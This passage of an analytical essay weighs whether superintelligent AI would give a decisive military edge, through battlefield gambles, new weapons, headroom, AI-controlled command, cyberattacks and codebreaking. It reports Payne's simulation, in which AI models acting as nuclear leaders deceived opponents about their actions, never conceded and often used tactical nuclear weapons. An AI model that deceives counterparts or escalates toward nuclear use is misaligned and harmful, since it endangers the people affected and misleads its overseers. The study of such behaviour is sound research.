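Weisiger's main historical example is the German attack on France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies into expecting the main attack in the Low Countries, then sent their strongest forces through the Ardennes forest. If the French and British generals had realised this sooner and moved their troops, they could have surrounded the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AGI could have identified the best available plan, but that the plan could still have failed.

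Better odds on each gamble compound over a whole war. Suppose an attacker has to win three gambles in a row. With a 60 percent chance each time, he succeeds 22 percent of the time. If better planning raises each chance to 80 percent, he succeeds 51 percent of the time, more than twice as often, but he still fails almost half the time. A more intelligent leader might also avoid unnecessary gambles, such as Hitler's declaration of war on the United States.

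Weisiger also argues that no amount of intelligence can find an easy way past defenders who have prepared well. An AGI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. But in his own example, France had a well-prepared defence on its border with Germany, and the Germans went around the end of it. Weisiger could reply that this would be much harder today, because he thinks modern firepower would destroy any large force that gathered in one place.

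Even a decisive victory on the battlefield may not achieve the victor's political aims. Weisiger points out that the United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He doubts that any AI's messages could persuade people to act against their core interests. If people suspected that the enemy's messages came from an AGI, they might resist more fiercely.

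The Spanish managed to rule Mexico, at first by working through local elites and keeping the existing system of tribute. How much control a victor needs also depends on what it wants. A government that only wanted to stop its rivals from building their own superintelligence might have to destroy their data centres but would not have to govern their cities.

### New weapons instead of better moves

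People who expect a decisive advantage answer Weisiger by arguing that a much greater intelligence would invent new weapons and methods, not just use existing ones better. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, which would turn a small lead into an insurmountable one. The leader's AI would then develop weapons such as huge drone swarms, missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear attack, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be enough.

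If weapons that exist when a war begins count as resources, the superintelligence would win because it had created far more resources in peacetime. That would still be an advantage from intelligence, but it would depend more on laboratories and factories than on command, so the evidence about generals has very little bearing on it.

Whether a small lead would keep growing depends on how AI progress speeds up. Suppose two countries' AI systems both double in ability every three months, and one country is six months ahead. Its AI is four times as capable as the other's now and will still be four times as capable in five years, although the absolute difference will have grown.

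Now suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. During the six months the second country spends on its first doubling, the leader completes its second after three months, its third after four and a half, and its fourth after just over five. In theory, the ratio then grows without limit. The dominance doctrine depends on something like this growth, and Grace notes that identifying a feedback loop doesn't show how fast it runs. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow it down.

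New weapons also lead to new defences. Weisiger gives the example of Ukraine, where both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. He expects the enemy to concentrate on destroying any technology that gives the other side a large advantage, so an army that relied on AGI would need constant replacements, and its factories would limit what it could do. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can reply that this assumes the defender has time to respond. If the leader invents a new weapon every week and the defender needs six months to counter each one, the counters always come too late. But even if the leader can invent a weapon in a week, it might need much longer to build it in large numbers.

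Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the doctrine. Weisiger thinks rational leaders would almost never try to disarm a nuclear power, because a single warhead that got through could do intolerable damage. If a country launched 400 warheads and the defender stopped 99 percent of them, four would still arrive. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the defender would need a 99.97 percent chance of stopping each warhead to have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 400. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might stop every launch at once, which is partly why supporters of the doctrine take cyberattacks seriously.

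In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a disagreement among scholars over whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues doubt that humans can judge this, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

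The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be confident in Fearon's conclusion, and it applies equally to Aschenbrenner's, since both are humans trying to predict what a much more intelligent side could do. Rendall and colleagues also make the more modest point that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

### How much room there is above human level

Premise 5 also depends on headroom, meaning how far performance at a task could rise above the best human level. Grace guesses there is a lot of headroom overall, but she thinks it varies by task. Forks, for example, may already be 95 percent as good as they can be, so a designer far better than any human couldn't make a fork twice as good. She expects more headroom where people use very inefficient methods, as in mental arithmetic, and where thinking speed is the main constraint.

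Some tasks in war are limited mainly by decision time and others by physical movement. Suppose a division needs three days to plan a move and seven days to drive to its new position. Instant planning would cut the total from ten days to seven, and greater intelligence could cut it further only by finding a better road or showing that the move is unnecessary. If a drone swarm spends nine-tenths of its time waiting for decisions, instant planning would make it ten times as fast. So a superintelligence would probably have a larger advantage in a war between drones than in one that depends on moving tanks and fuel by road.

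Competition creates another kind of headroom, because being slightly better than the opponent is valuable however good a player becomes. But if both sides improve equally, neither gains. Grace imagines a world in which "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys" and nothing changes. Headroom from competition therefore supports premise 5 when only one side has a superintelligence, as in the case Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but not when its rivals have one too.

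The room for improvement also depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes. Generals presumably make many more than the best Stratego player in the world, and even he made enough mistakes for a program to beat him most of the time.

### Officers who expect machines to command

Gerras and Hill (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that nobody should assume human intuition will always be better than AI at military decisions. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought people could trust an expert's intuition only if the expert had worked in a predictable environment, practised repeatedly and received quick, clear feedback. Wars seldom offer any of these conditions. Commanders who make bad decisions may also die before they can learn from them, whereas a military AI can more easily survive its mistakes.

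Gerras and Hill also cite Paul Meehl, a psychologist who found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as clinicians did. This is weaker support for military AI, because building such a formula requires records of many similar cases, and there are few records of similar wars. The lack of feedback that makes generals unreliable would also make it hard to train an AI to replace them. Gerras and Hill answer that newer AI systems can learn from far fewer examples. They want researchers to test the theory that human judgment is superior, but they don't claim that it must be inferior.

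James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any military that insists on human involvement will lose. In his scenario, thousands of drone swarms attack at once while software agents make decisions in microseconds. Officers would write down the commander's intentions beforehand in a document perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, which would be the last order they gave.

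Lacey's evidence comes partly from American operations against Iran. He reports that an AI system called Smart Maven made targeting five times as fast, that adding Anthropic's model Claude made it another ten times as fast, and that this allowed more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days (over 340 a day). These figures show how much AI can speed up targeting, but not whether the strikes achieved the war's aims.

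Lacey's argument is mainly about speed. If both sides have equally capable AI, the side that waits for a human to approve each decision may well lose, but not because it is less intelligent. His scenario also uses up drones extremely quickly, with the enemy destroying "the first few million" before the main attack arrives. Ukraine makes about eight million a year by his figures, so three million would be more than four months of its production. Lacey thinks American industry could make hundreds of millions. He also concedes that AGI might fail in situations outside its training data, and that an enemy who lost the battle of the machines might refuse to surrender, in which case armies would have to send in ground troops.

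### Nuclear crises played by AI

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models behave as leaders in a crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who took more risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

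On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted what the opponent would do. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw them as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

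The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and often deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its opponents had the record of earlier turns but didn't adapt.

Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won six, and Gemini won four. GPT-5.2's record depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It lost all four games without one, often after correctly noticing that its opponent was exploiting its restraint. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, and twice destroyed Gemini shortly after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

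A split at least this uneven in GPT-5.2's wins and losses would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the pattern could be luck. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Still, GPT-5.2's play in the games without deadlines resembles that of Clausewitz's clever officers who lacked resolution, because it could describe its problem accurately but did not act on the description.

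The simulation is weak evidence about premise 5. No humans played, and nobody measured the models' intelligence separately from their results, so the games can't show whether a more intelligent player would beat a less intelligent one. Much stronger models have appeared since. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but that doesn't make them better strategists.

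Winning these games was also very different from achieving a government's aims. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. When a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time. The scoring counted a player who took enough territory as the winner, but few real leaders would consider gaining a province in a nuclear war a success. A more capable AI that defined victory the same way might just reach such results more reliably.

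### Cyberattacks and codebreaking

Weisiger thinks AGI would be most likely to outperform humans by a wide margin in cyber conflict, where it might be far better at finding and exploiting weak points in computer systems. An AI could also practise break-ins many times, as it can practise a game, because it learns quickly whether each one has worked. Few of a war leader's decisions allow such repeated practice with quick feedback.

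Even so, Weisiger doubts that an AGI could leave an enemy defenceless. The AGI would have no reliable way into computers that are physically cut off from other networks. Cyberattacks have done real damage, but they have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to use all its cyber weapons.

People who expect a decisive advantage could argue that the record of human attackers doesn't show what a far better attacker could do. But precautions against human attackers would also hinder an AI. A government that feared a superintelligence could disconnect more of its systems from networks, though its forces would then find it harder to share information.

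Codebreaking would be another direct route from intelligence to military advantage. A government that could secretly read its enemy's messages would have something like the advantage Bletchley Park gave the British. It would still need forces that could use what it learned, as Freyberg's defence of Crete showed. The enemy could switch to better cryptography, though that wouldn't protect messages already intercepted and stored.
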